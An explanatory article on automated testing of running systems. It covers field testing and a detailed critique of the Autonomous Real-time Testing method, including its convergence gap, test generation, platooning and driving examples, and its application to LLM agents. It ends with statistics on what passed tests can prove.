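# Testing artificial intelligence and other complex systems automatically while they run

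## What it means to test a system while it runs

Run-time testing means giving a system chosen inputs and judging its responses while the system is in service. Developers test nearly all software before they release it. Run-time testing continues after release, when a website is taking orders, a robot is carrying plates or a computer chip is already in a data centre. People usually test this way because the system will meet conditions that its developers could not reproduce, or will itself change. They can choose and judge the tests by hand, but the work is slow and never finished, so researchers have tried to automate it. In 2017 Thomas Fehlmann and Eberhard Kranich named one such scheme Autonomous Real-time Testing (ART).

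### Tests, monitors and delivery pipelines

A test gives a system an input, compares the response with an expected one, and produces a verdict, usually pass or fail. The *oracle* is whatever decides the verdict, which may be a formula, a second program or a person. The *system under test* is the program or machine being tested.

Fuller definitions also cover what comes before and after the input. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on testing robots, takes four elements from the ISO 29119 software-testing standards: a precondition, an input, an expected outcome and a postcondition. For a robot waiter, the review's running example, the precondition includes the robot's starting position, its map and its estimate of where it is. The input might be a call to a table, and the expected outcome that the robot gets there without hitting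 anyone or exceeding 0.8 metres per second. The postcondition is the state of the robot and the restaurant afterwards. In a laboratory, the tester can arrange the precondition at will, for instance by sending what *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) calls prefix values, inputs that bring the software into the right state. In a working restaurant, the guests and the kitchen determine much of the precondition, and the postcondition affects them.

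A thermostat shows how testing a running system differs from watching it. Suppose the thermostat should turn the heating on when the room falls below 19 °C, and an update in May stops it from doing so. A *runtime monitor*, a program that watches a running system and reports when a stated property is broken, reads the temperature and the state of the boiler. It uses few resources and is nearly harmless, but it can find faults only in situations that arise on their own, so it would not report this one until the first cold night of October. A run-time test could feed the thermostat a false reading of 15 °C in June, check for a command to heat within a minute, and find the fault the same day. But if the thermostat works, the test will heat the house in June unless someone has disconnected the boiler.

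*Runtime verification* is the rigorous form of such watching. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers write a property in a formal language and a monitor checks it against a trace, a finite sequence of observations of the system. The check can happen during the run or afterwards on stored traces. Runtime verification gives precise information about what the system did, but it covers only the runs that occurred. Ordinary operational monitoring is looser, collecting response times, error counts and logs and often leaving a person to decide what counts as wrong.

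Software companies also run many automated tests as part of delivery, which they call *continuous testing*. Whenever a developer changes the code, a pipeline of tools builds the new version and tests it so that the team can decide whether to release it. These are real tests, with chosen inputs and verdicts, but they normally run on a release candidate in an imitation of the production environment. For the thermostat, the pipeline would test the new firmware with the 15 °C reading before any house received the update.

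*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) deals with defective chips that pass the factory's tests and later produce wrong results. It treats testing and watching as complementary: applying special test patterns to chips in the field, and detecting errors while the chips do their normal work. Either can run periodically or in response to an event, such as a sign that a machine is not working properly. Tests in the field can use more extensive patterns because they can take far longer than tests in the factory, where time is expensive.

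### The three kinds of field testing

*Field testing* means testing a system in the place where it is used, or with data from that place. *A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques*, by Bertolino, Braione and colleagues, is the most complete overview of the subject. Starting in 2018 with 1,238 search results, they selected 80 peer-reviewed studies published from 1989 to 2017. They left out runtime verification, hardware testing and A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares what they do. They sort the remaining techniques into three kinds and illustrate them with FooZon, an imaginary online shop.

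*Ex-vivo testing* takes place in-house, using data from the field. FooZon's testers record real transactions from several countries and use them to test a new version in the laboratory. The live shop supplies the data but receives no test inputs, so ex-vivo testing is closer to a related method than to a form of run-time testing.

*Offline testing* takes place in the production environment, on a separate instance of the software. FooZon duplicates the component that completes purchases and sends test purchases to the duplicate, so that nobody ships goods for them. A second instance can be expensive, and it may still affect resources it shares with the original.

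*Online testing* uses the working instance itself. Simulated customers browse and place actual orders alongside real customers. This gives the most representative results of the three approaches, but FooZon may have to pay for the goods, and a simulated customer may take the last item in stock from a real one. Some companies accept such risks where safety is not at stake. Netflix, for example, has long tested the robustness of its cloud services in operation, a practice called chaos engineering.

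The word "online" has a different meaning in research on driving software. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) call a test offline when a neural network receives a fixed set of images and a program measures the error in each steering angle it predicts. They call a test online when the network steers a vehicle, usually a simulated one, and each command changes the next camera image. They compared the two methods on three steering networks, in more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Offline tests missed many of the safety violations that online tests found, because small errors can add up along a road. This is good evidence for testing a network inside its control loop, but it doesn't show whether cars should be tested in traffic. Cloud engineers use another term, "live testing", for tests in production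 that cause no unacceptable disturbance.

### What the survey found

Bertolino and colleagues asked how people test in the field, what they test, what the tests require, and how people manage them. Their main counts are below. A study can appear more than once in some rows.

| Question | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Where do the test cases originate? | In-house 32; in-house with field data 9; in the field 32 |
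| What is the strategy? | Anticipate failures 63; react to failures 5; both 5 |
| What is the target? | Side effects of a change 37; a changed feature 28; a new feature 24; a changed environment 19 |
| How large is the part under test? | Unit 45; subsystem 29; whole system 25; system of systems 2 |
| On what kind of application? | Server 59; desktop 11; embedded 10; mobile 1 |
| What judges the response? | No specific oracle 34; some oracle 46, of which 20 describe how it works |
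| Do the authors address privacy or security? | Yes 8 |
| Do the authors discuss who runs which tests, and when? | Yes 20, of which 6 develop an explicit strategy |

The counts cover published proposals, so they show where researchers have worked but not how well the methods perform in industry. Most of that work concerns servers, where spare computing power makes it easy to run a second copy of the system. The survey found only one study of phones, which have few resources to spare and strict security rules, although their variety of devices and settings would seem to make them an ideal subject. Most schemes start a test when something happens, such as a reconfiguration or the arrival of a new component, and few test at regular intervals.

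Although 32 studies in the survey create test cases in the field, Bertolino and colleagues found that many approaches still relied on human work and existing tests, and that fully automated generation of field tests was missing. Many studies also assumed there was some way to keep tests separate from normal operation, and few measured how much that separation slowed the system.

The survey covers literature up to 2017, and later projects have automated some of the steps. *E-Test* (2025) uses a language model to choose which situations that arise in production are worth turning into tests, and relies on older field-testing methods to collect the situations and run the tests. *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data* (2025) describes ex-vivo tests that adapt when certain triggers occur, designed for body sensor networks, which are sets of wearable medical sensors. *Test Plan Generation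 for Live Testing of Cloud Services* (2025) addresses the planning of tests in production, which is tedious and error-prone by hand.

### Why test after release

A system that learns, or that its makers update, gradually becomes different from the one they tested. Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) point out in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* that the same input can lead to a different result once a system has adapted to its work. Developers may ship a pre-trained model whose later behaviour depends on the data it receives in operation. Ordinary updates can also cause problems, since a repair in one place can break something in another. Faults of this kind are the most common target in the survey.

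The surroundings can also change while the program stays the same. Bertolino and colleagues note that a server's hardware may last for years, that users alter their settings now and then, and that a phone's battery level and network connection change quickly. Developers cannot test every combination in-house. For robots, simulation helps only partly. Caldas and colleagues report that robot developers prefer real-world experiments because simulators do not imitate physical phenomena realistically enough. Chur and colleagues list friction, the deformation of materials and sensor noise among the differences. Song and colleagues describe how a man with 99 mobile phones in a child's cart caused Google Maps to wrongly report a traffic jam, without anyone changing the program.

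Finally, a system's boundary changes when it joins other systems. An online shop may find and call a payment service that did not exist when its developers tested the shop. Bertolino and colleagues attribute the burst of research from 2007 onwards mostly to service-oriented architectures, which build applications out of separate services, because nobody had central control over the whole for testing. This seems the strongest of the three reasons, because nobody can test a combination beforehand if it forms only during operation. Yet only two of the survey's 80 studies dealt with the largest such combinations, systems of systems, in which independent systems cooperate as the need arises.

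### What practitioners lacked

Song and colleagues studied how industry copes with such systems. They read 45 papers, held a focus group with eight people in April 2020, and interviewed five practitioners from the automotive, mobility and manufacturing industries.

The clearest gap was that none of the standards that came up specified how to test a fully autonomous system. ISO 26262, a standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, includes techniques such as code review and testing for *coverage*, the share of a defined set of items that tests have exercised. Song and colleagues hold that these techniques no longer apply once deep neural networks perform the task. Testers also had no settled way to phrase requirements, choose an oracle, or repeat earlier tests when the system changed halfway through.

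Data were also expensive to collect, label and validate, and one interviewee had struggled to get data across organisations because of disputes over ownership. Failures were hard to record and reproduce, especially crashes and near-crashes. Existing tools had not compensated for any of these problems. A solution architect in the car industry therefore did not expect to know everything beforehand and preferred to proceed step by step, since "when we start testing, we will get the data".

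These were small groups, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and some members of the focus group were academics. Their answers provide a useful list of problems but cannot show how common each one is. The complaint persists in robotics, at least. Chur and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe testing there as fragmented and often ad hoc. Among the papers they classed under test environments, 43 concern simulation and 13 the real world. Caldas and colleagues tried to fill the gap for robots that use ROS, a widely used software framework, with 20 guidelines, eight for developers and 12 for quality-assurance teams. They validated the guidelines through two questionnaires with 55 answers in all. The questionnaires measured whether experts find the advice clear, applicable and useful, but not whether robots fail less often when developers follow it.

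### What "autonomous" and "real-time" can mean

"Autonomous" may describe the system under test or the testing. Song and colleagues found fair agreement that an autonomous system performs tasks in an unstructured environment without human supervision, but their interviewees disagreed on whether it must evolve by itself or can follow fixed rules. People can write tests for either kind of system by hand, and software can test an ordinary web shop without human help.

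When "autonomous" describes the testing, it covers a wide range. At the simplest level, a scheduler runs scripts that people wrote. More autonomous tools also select tests and decide when to run them, and still more autonomous ones invent inputs and judge the responses. Feldt, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Autonomous Testing Agents via Conversational Large Language Models*, classify testing tools built on language models by their level of autonomy. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) defines a *test agent* as autonomous or semi-autonomous software that can observe changes in a system, keep explicit testing goals, and "generate, select or execute" tests. Because of the "or", an agent that only executes other people's tests would qualify. A claim of autonomy is therefore hard to assess without knowing who or what invents the inputs, decides when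 to test and judges the results. The judging deserves the most suspicion, because many of the studies in the survey named no specific oracle.

"Real-time" can mean "during operation" in a loose sense or "before a deadline" in a strict one. Control engineers normally use the strict sense, in which a correct answer that arrives too late counts as a failure. Testing a thermostat requires only the loose sense, because a house cools slowly and a result within the hour is soon enough. A test meant to stop a car from acting on a wrong steering command may have to produce a result within a fraction of a second. Tests that do not meet a deadline can still warn an operator or help improve the next version, but they cannot block the response they have just evaluated. If the system being tested has its own deadlines, these also limit the tests, because a test that takes up the processor can delay the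 system's work.

### What a builder has to decide

Anyone who sets out to build a scheme for run-time testing faces these questions, roughly in this order:

- What procedure can generate, run and judge tests without people? ART is one detailed proposal.
- How much does a long series of passed tests prove, when nobody can try every input?
- Where else can test cases come from during operation, and which of them should run first?
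- How can an oracle recognise a right answer that nobody has written down?
- How can tests run on a live system without corrupting its data, slowing its work or hurting someone?
- When a test fails, should the system raise an alarm, switch to a simpler behaviour or attempt a repair?
- What changes when the system under test is a language model, or an agent that acts through other software?

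## The Autonomous Real-time Testing procedure, step by step

ART began with systems whose boundaries change during operation, for example when an unknown device joins a home network or one autonomous car meets another. In *Autonomous Real-time Software & Systems Testing*, Fehlmann and Kranich (2017) argued that the enlarged system needs new tests before it makes any decision that could harm people. No test team is present at that moment, so they proposed automating the tests.

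Both men work for Euro Project Office, a firm in Zürich and Duisburg. *Autonomous Real-Time Software & Systems Testing* (Fehlmann, 2018) presented the procedure as seven steps to an audience from the car industry. In the book *Autonomous Real-Time Testing*, Fehlmann (2020) called for new tests after every update and whenever the system has learned something. COSMIC (2020), the organisation behind the measurement standard that ART uses, announced the book on its website.

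### The seven steps

ART measures the functional size of software by counting *data movements*, which the COSMIC standard (ISO/IEC 19761) divides into four types. An entry brings a group of data in from a user or device, an exit sends one out, a read retrieves one from storage, and a write stores one. Each movement counts as one unit, written CFP. A thermostat that receives a temperature, reads the target from memory, sends a command to the boiler and writes a line in a log has a functional size of 4 CFP.

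Tests are measured in the same unit. The size of a test case is the number of data movements it executes, and the *test size* of a suite is the sum of its cases' sizes. *Test intensity* is test size divided by functional size. Coverage is the percentage of data movements that at least one case executes. Testers can calculate all of these figures without the source code, so they can also use them for a cloud service or a neural network.

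Fehlmann describes requirements as *user stories*, short statements of who wants what and why, and groups test cases with a common purpose into *test stories*. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Rank the users' needs. Testers question users, observe them at work and compare the needs in pairs. The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a decision method, turns the comparisons into weights.
2. Write the user stories and draw a map of the data movements that they require. Fehlmann's example has eight user stories and 56 data movements.
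3. Link the two. For each need and each user story, count the data movements that serve the need. If the resulting balance differs too much from the users' priorities, count in more data movements and repeat.
4. Link test stories to user stories. Testers choose the test stories, add cases and count data movements until the balance of the tests matches the priorities of the user stories. The example has 19 test stories and a test size of 198 CFP.
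5. Run these first tests and count the data movements with defects. If the defects cluster in a way that the distribution of tests does not explain, look for a special cause. Repair and repeat until no defects remain.
6. Switch on the generator, which makes new cases out of old ones, counts their data movements and selects some of them to run. Begin with dry runs.
7. Analyse the defects that the generated tests find, identify weak spots and improve the system.

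People do most of the work in the first five steps, and the automation begins with the sixth. Fehlmann calls step 4 "an expert judgment, not a count, not automatic." Fehlmann and Kranich describe the step as more mechanical in *Kundenorientiertes Testen von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (customer-oriented testing of artificial intelligence). If testers know which data movements serve each user story and which ones each test executes, they can fill in the links by tracing. But somebody still has to decide in step 3 which data movements serve which user stories. The generator later works towards a target that people set by hand, so generating more tests won't restore a need they forgot.

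Defect density can also mislead. Fehlmann's status summary for the example reports three defects and a defect density of 1.5%, which is three divided by the test size of 198. Dividing by the map's functional size, which has grown to 60 CFP by then, would give 5%. A team that doubled its test size and found no new defects would halve its reported defect density without repairing anything.

### The convergence gap

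Steps 3, 4 and 6 of ART all depend on the *convergence gap*, the distance between the priorities that users set and the priorities that the tests reflect. Fehlmann took this number from quality function deployment (QFD), a product-planning method in which engineers use a matrix to relate customers' needs to technical features. In *The impact of linear algebra on QFD*, Fehlmann (2005) called it the convergence factor. Fehlmann had first presented the mathematics at a conference in 2003.

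Both sets of priorities take the form of a profile, a list of weights scaled so that their squares add up to one. The gap is the Euclidean distance between the two profiles:

gap = √[(g₁ − a₁)² + (g₂ − a₂)² + … + (gₙ − aₙ)²]

where g stands for a goal and a for an achieved weight. In the 2018 talk the same formula checks step 3. Six needs have the goals 0.31, 0.54, 0.27, 0.37, 0.32 and 0.56, and the achieved weights are 0.28, 0.57, 0.27, 0.34, 0.31 and 0.56. The differences are 0.03, 0.03, 0, 0.03, 0.01 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.0028, and the square root is 0.053, which Fehlmann prints as 0.05. He sets a tolerated range of 0.10 and an outer limit of 0.20.

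The achieved profile is harder to obtain. One might expect a user story's weight to be its share of the test size, but in the German article Fehlmann and Kranich calculate it with eigenvectors. Kranich (2023), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Procedure for QFD*, gives the equation:

AAᵀy = λy

A is the matrix of counts, with a row for each user story and a column for each test story. Aᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, y is the achieved profile and λ is a number that only affects the scale. The approach resembles AHP, which also derives its weights from eigenvectors, as *Using AHP in QFD* (2016) explains.

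A thermostat with two user stories shows what the equation does. The numbers in the last two columns are data movements.

| User story | Goal | Cold-night tests | Ordinary-day tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat a cold room | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Show the temperature | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |

Both user stories start with a provisional weight of 1. The weight of each test story is the sum of its counts, each multiplied by the weight of the corresponding user story. This gives 2 + 1 = 3 for the cold night and 1 + 2 = 3 for the ordinary day. The user stories are then reweighted in the same way, using the weights of the test stories. Heating receives 2×3 + 1×3 = 9, and the display receives 1×3 + 2×3 = 9. The proportions have not changed, so this is the solution. If they had changed, the two steps would be repeated until the proportions settled. Scaled to length one, the achieved profile is 0.71 and 0.71, and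 its distance from the goals is 0.14, which is outside the tolerated range.

If the testers add one more data movement for heating to the cold-night tests, the top-left cell becomes 3. The profile becomes 0.85 and 0.53, and the gap shrinks to an acceptable 0.09. The same calculation reproduces the published figures in the German article, where three user stories and five test stories yield 0.46, 0.73 and 0.52 against goals of 0.38, 0.78 and 0.49, a gap of 0.10.

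The gap measures how well the testing effort fits the priorities, not how much testing was done or how reliable the system is. If every cell in the table were multiplied by 100, there would be a hundred times as many tests, but the gap would still be 0.14. The cells count the data movements that tests execute, whether the tests pass or fail, so a thermostat that failed every test would have the same gap as one that passed them all. Reliability has to be calculated separately, from how often the system fails.

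It is also unclear how small a gap should be. *The New ISO/WD 16355 Standard, Transfer Functions*, a paper on the QFD standard, calls it crucial to know how much statistical variation is tolerable. The outer limit is 0.20 in the 2018 talk and 0.15 in the German article, but neither text explains how its limit relates to the number of faults that tests miss. Without that, we can't tell whether a suite with a gap of 0.09 is any better than one with a gap of 0.14.

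### How the generator makes and selects tests

Fehlmann distinguishes four levels of generated test case. Suppose the thermostat has passed a test in which a reading of 15 °C leads to a command to heat. At level 1 the generator changes only the data, for example to 12 °C. At level 2 it adds a new kind of input, such as a humidity reading, but expects the same response. At level 3 the kind of input stays the same, but new values require a new response, so a reading of 22 °C should turn the heating off. At level 4 both the kind of input and the response are new. For example, a sensor reports an open window, and the thermostat should warn the user and wait.

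Levels 1 and 2 are much easier to automate than levels 3 and 4 because the original test supplies the expected response, while levels 3 and 4 require a new one. *The Fixpoint Combinator in Combinatory Logic*, a conference talk by Fehlmann and Kranich (2021), describes a generator that produces only test cases it can prove to yield correct results for privacy and safe driving. The talk does not show such a proof, which would be the hardest part of the scheme for a car in traffic.

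Their theory does offer a way to obtain some expected responses, by combining tests. They write a test as an *arrow term*:

{x₁, x₂, …, xₙ} → y

The x's are preconditions and inputs, and y is the expected response, preferably a range rather than an exact value. When one test establishes what another test presupposes, the two can form a chain. Suppose one thermostat test shows that a low sensor voltage makes the software record "room cold". Another shows that "room cold" together with "someone at home" produces a command to heat. The combined test supplies the low voltage and the information that someone is at home, and expects the command. For whole sets of tests M and N, the rule is:

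M • N = {y | {x₁, …, xₘ} → y is in M, and every xᵢ is in N}

Fehlmann and Kranich combine two tests only if both pass and their data movements overlap. The first condition makes sense because a failed test gives the next one nothing to build on, and without the overlap nobody could execute the combination. Most combinations stay within one test story and vary its data, but tests can also connect different components, such as a train's doors and its driving controls. These combinations are probably the most valuable, because different teams often build and test such components separately.

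The rule comes from *combinatory logic*, an algebra whose only operation is applying one object to another. Moses Schönfinkel and Haskell Curry developed it to avoid the quantifiers of ordinary logic ("for all", "there exists"), and in 1981 Erwin Engeler showed that sets of arrow terms obey its laws. Applying one set of arrow terms to another always yields a third, so a generator can continue indefinitely. Fehlmann and Kranich describe the growing suite as a sequence in which each suite contains the one before, X₀ ⊆ X₁ ⊆ X₂ and so on, and they call the solution it approaches an *attractor*.

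The mathematics supports weaker claims than this vocabulary suggests. Every y that the rule produces was already the response of some test in M, so combining a finite set of tests can produce existing responses in new ways, but not the unprecedented responses of level 4. If each suite in a sequence contains the previous one, the suites are certain to grow, but they may not find more faults or come closer to the users' priorities.

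Fehlmann and Kranich acknowledge in the German article that the algebra does not distinguish relevant tests from irrelevant ones. Relevance has to be judged by the convergence gap, which tends to widen as the suite grows. In their example, a small model of 8 CFP for recognising scenes in videos, the test size rises from 152 to 230 CFP and the gap from 0.10 to 0.15. They expect further tests to usually widen the gap. Real matrices have hundreds of rows and columns, so generating many tests and then discarding most of them would be impractical.

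Their remedy is a search they call "winding stairs". A program goes through the matrix cell by cell. For each cell, it calculates the gap with the present count, with one more and with one less, and keeps the count that gives the smallest gap. It repeats this pass until no change reduces the gap. The counts are whole numbers within limits, so the search must stop, though it may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A matrix of 200 by 200 has 40,000 cells and needs up to 80,000 new gap calculations per pass. Most tests cover several user stories, so changing one cell also changes others. The authors therefore suggest restricting the search to changes that the available tests can produce.

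The option of one less deserves some caution. It means discarding tests because they disturb the balance, whatever they might have found.

### A truck asks to join a platoon

Fehlmann's most detailed example in 2018 was truck platooning. Several trucks drive in a line, closer together than human drivers could safely manage, and software passes the leading truck's steering, acceleration and braking on to the trucks behind it. His model of the platoon software has about 90 data movements.

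Suppose a heavily loaded truck catches up with a platoon on a wet road and sends a request to join. The platoon's software obtains a key to encrypt all further messages and checks whether the truck's software supports platooning. The platoon driver, who leads the line, then approves or rejects the request.

A separate function of 15 CFP carries out the tests. It reads the data on the platoon and the new truck, including weight, load, engine and braking efficiency, then fetches the stored test cases and extends them to suit the truck and the road. For example, a stored case about braking with 20 tonnes on a dry road might become one with 38 tonnes on a wet road. The new case is level 1 if the correct response stays the same, and level 3 if the truck should now keep a longer distance, in which case the software needs a value for the extra distance. The function executes the cases, requests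 the truck's behaviour, records the responses and displays the results to the platoon driver, who acknowledges them.

So a person admits the truck and a person sees the test results, but the two steps are only weakly connected. In Fehlmann's numbered map, the approval is the sixth data movement and the tests begin with the eleventh. Each function has its own trigger, so a developer could run the tests first, but the map contains no message for refusing a truck that fails the tests. The driver would have to notice the result and disconnect the truck. This falls short of the 2017 proposal, in which the tests come before any dangerous decision.

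Fehlmann does not make clear whether the data movement "ask for behaviour" requires the new truck to brake or only to report how it would respond to an obstacle. Asking for a report is quick and harmless on a motorway, but a truck with worn brakes can still give the correct answer. Making the truck brake is more informative but also more dangerous. Fehlmann also lists situations that platoons could not yet handle, such as two platoons meeting on a ramp, cars trying to merge, and sudden rain or snow.

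### Numbers from a driving system

In 2021 Fehlmann and Kranich showed a test suite for a driving application before and after the generator had extended it. The application has a functional size of 30 CFP, six user stories and 11 test stories.

| | Initial suite | After the generator ran | After more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test size (CFP) | 670 | 745 | 824 |
| Test intensity | 22.3 | 24.8 | 27.5 |
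| Convergence gap | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Tolerated range | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Defects found | not given | 0 | 0 |

According to the last slide, the gap "opens" after a few more test cases. But the printed value falls from 0.13 to 0.10 at that point, and the tolerated range has widened to 0.15, so the remark would fit the previous step instead.

The matrix shows that all 75 CFP of the first extension went to two test stories, "people around" and "obstacle ahead". These tests matter most to pedestrians, but they pushed the gap out of its tolerated range. The next 79 CFP went mainly to finding and changing the route and to braking, and the gap recovered. A generator that selected tests strictly by the gap could therefore have rejected some tests about people and obstacles because there were too few about navigation.

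The goals are also odd. The user story "amend my way", about changing the route, has a weight of 0.54, while "able to stop" has 0.53 and "obstacle" only 0.35, even though users ranked avoiding incidents first among their needs, at 0.59. The weights of the user stories also depend on how many data movements serve each need, so a function that transfers a lot of data gets a higher weight. But in a car, a function with very few data movements can matter most. Testers could correct this by giving safety requirements a fixed minimum of tests, outside the balance.

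Finding zero defects could mean that the software was sound or that the tests could not reveal its faults. Fehlmann and Kranich do not name a vehicle or program as the source of the figures, which may be purely illustrative. Planting known faults in the software and counting how many the generated tests find would be a more informative demonstration.

The same talk applies the method to a real project, a double-decker intercity train that entered regular service in late 2020 instead of 2013. The authors rank 29 operator needs in eight groups and connect 32 test stories for driving, passenger information and doors. Consistent terminology ranked highest among the needs, which surprised them. The example shows how combined tests begin to fill the parts of the matrix between components, but it includes no count of defects found.

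The train control example also shows how unreliable the rankings can be. Its comparison table rates the human interface as three times as important as reliability, and independence as nine times as important as reliability. Independence should then be about three times as important as the human interface, but the table rates the human interface as seven times as important as independence. Analysts who use AHP normally check for such contradictions before they rely on the weights. All later steps in ART, including the choice of generated tests, depend on these weights.

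### How far the evidence goes

Learning systems are the main reason for ART, but its coverage figure is least informative for them. A neural network that recognises pedestrians may be represented by a single data movement, in which an image goes in and a category comes out. One picture is enough to cover that movement, so testers learn almost nothing from 100% coverage about how the network handles fog, darkness or a cyclist behind a bush.

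Fehlmann and Kranich want to test what a network has learned rather than the network itself, as an examiner questions a candidate without scanning the brain. That is reasonable, but an examination is only as good as its questions, and counting data movements does not help to choose them. For vision systems, they take new test cases mainly from further images and videos. Someone has to classify these by hand, which they describe as the same kind of work as preparing training data. The article proposes a test process that works without human intervention, but the part that matters most for a learning system still needs people.

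In 2018, Fehlmann listed unresolved problems without replying to them there. COSMIC counts were not mainstream, and common code quality tools, such as SonarQube, did not produce them automatically. Test metrics were virtually unknown, and customers did not understand them or the measures of software size. Excitement about self-driving cars hid the need for safety and privacy. The method also did not transfer easily to IFPUG function points, a rival measure of software size. Later work responds to some of these problems, for instance by requiring that users receive the test results while they operate the system. Most of the problems concern how to get ART adopted, and the list does not include the question of whether ART finds more faults than a simpler method.

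Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison that would answer this, or an account of ART in use by people other than its creators. A fair comparison would give the same number of tests to ART, to random selection and to an experienced tester, on a system with known faults. *The Neural Algebra and Its Impact on Design and Test* (Fehlmann and Kranich, 2024) says that ART "is not yet available", since most of the technology exists but its implementation lags behind. It also allows the tests to run while the product is not in use. This removes much of the danger for a parked car, but it does not help when a truck is about to join a platoon at 80 km/h.

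Parts of the procedure are useful on their own. Before release and without a generator, a team can map data movements, find the ones no test covers, and check whether its testing effort roughly matches its priorities.

### The later work on AI agents

*Automated Testing of AI Agents* (Fehlmann and Kranich, April 2026) applies the method to AI agents, programs in which a large language model carries out tasks for an organisation. It starts from a distinction that Fehlmann and Kranich made in 2024 between objects that a system should recognise, concepts that it should learn, and rules that it must always obey. For objects and concepts, a test can only show that the system is right in a certain percentage of cases. The compulsory rules are ordinary deterministic software, and an ordinary test can show whether a response obeys them.

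Their design puts a rule-based checker beside the language model. The checker takes the model's response to a request and tries to derive a matching chain of causes and effects from the organisation's rules. The agent acts only if the response agrees with those rules. Because every action has to pass the checker, the authors treat an agent's compliance with business processes as a compulsory requirement that they can test in the traditional way.

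The model of such an agent has 20 data movements, and its test suite has 14 test cases in four test stories. In one case, bad request data should lead to no execution, and in another, valid data should lead to an explanation. The goal weights for responding, explaining and performing are 0.69, 0.40 and 0.60. The achieved weights are 0.72, 0.41 and 0.55, and the gap between the two sets is 0.06. The test size is 207 CFP, which gives an intensity of about 10.

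Each data movement carries exactly one group of data, so once a tester has specified the valid range of each group, software can draw test data from that range and run the test case without additional code. This works even for services whose code is not accessible, if the agent's components have programming interfaces. Automating these steps removes some of the labour of the 2018 procedure, at least for systems that someone has modelled in this way.

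The authors conclude that 14 cases are enough to test an agent effectively for compliance with its business processes. They report no defects, failure rates or trial with a deployed agent, and the column for measured defects in their table is empty. How well the tests work depends heavily on how complete the rules are. If a customer asks for a winter coat, a simple rule can catch an agent that offers one for €80 when the listed price is €100. But if the agent offers a raincoat at its correct price, the response matches the price list and is still wrong. Similarly, a case that expects "an explanation" can pass with a false one, unless the valid range excludes it.

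In *Explainable AI in View of Ancient Philosophy* (June 2026), Fehlmann and Kranich propose another use for the convergence gap. A system could use it to learn continuously, by comparing the effects of its actions with a reference and adjusting its weights. They consider this easy for a system that does mathematics, because a program such as Wolfram|Alpha can supply the reference. For a system that plays the violin, recordings by masters exist, but Fehlmann and Kranich do not know how to measure the distance between a master's recording and a student's attempt. They can measure loudness, but doubt that this would help the student improve.

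## How much running tests can prove

A thermostat with 30 on/off settings has about a billion possible combinations (2³⁰). A program that tests 1,000 combinations a second would test them all in 12 days. With 60 settings it would need about 36 million years, because each added setting doubles the number of combinations. Most software has far more than 60 such choices, so any series of run-time tests is only a sample, and what it proves has to be worked out statistically.

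### Order, timing and learning

These figures assume that a response depends only on the current settings, but in most systems it also depends on earlier inputs. A control panel with ten buttons allows ten billion different sequences of ten presses, which would take 116 days to test at 1,000 a second. Sequences of 12 presses would take 32 years. *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) therefore limits exhaustive *black-box testing*, in which testers see only inputs and outputs, to systems without memory that have a finite number of inputs, such as simple logic circuits.

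Timing adds more cases to test. Many programs run several threads, which are streams of instructions that take turns or run in parallel. Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways. Electronic Design's *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems* describes such programs as deterministic in theory but too complex to treat that way in practice. Testers usually cannot control the order in which the steps run, so the same test may pass on one run and fail on another.

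Learning adds still more cases to test, because each retraining can change responses that testers have already checked. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) treats it as certain that deployed models will meet conditions that were not in their training data.

A bridge that can carry 40 tonnes can also carry 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. A thermostat that works at 15 °C and 17 °C can fail at 16 °C. Testers may still try one input to represent a group, but they need to know something about how the program works inside to justify the grouping. For this reason, Porter, McAnally and colleagues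 (2020) ask in *Trustworthy Autonomy* for military systems whose decisions testers can inspect. They hold that testers of a black box cannot draw conclusions about situations they have not tried.

### The rule of three

Suppose every test has the same probability p of producing a failure, and no result affects another. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure probability of p or more with 95% confidence, testers need a run of passes so long that it would occur at most 5% of the time if the probability really were p:

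(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p and ln(0.05) almost exactly −3, so the number of tests is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure probability to rule out | Passes needed | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
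| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed from 3/p to 4.7/p, and two failures raise it to 6.3/p. If nothing fails but the testers want 99% confidence, they need 4.6/p tests. The confidence level describes how rarely the method gives a wrong conclusion. It does not mean that this system has a 95% probability of being good enough. Nobody can calculate that probability without some assumption about how good the system was likely to be before testing.

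The rule also works with time. To show fewer than one failure per billion hours, a single machine would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without failing. The target comes from civil aviation, where authorities allow fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, although the requirement formally excludes software faults. Even a target this strict leaves some risk across a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each meeting the target for one critical system, would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

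### The case against measuring ultra-high reliability

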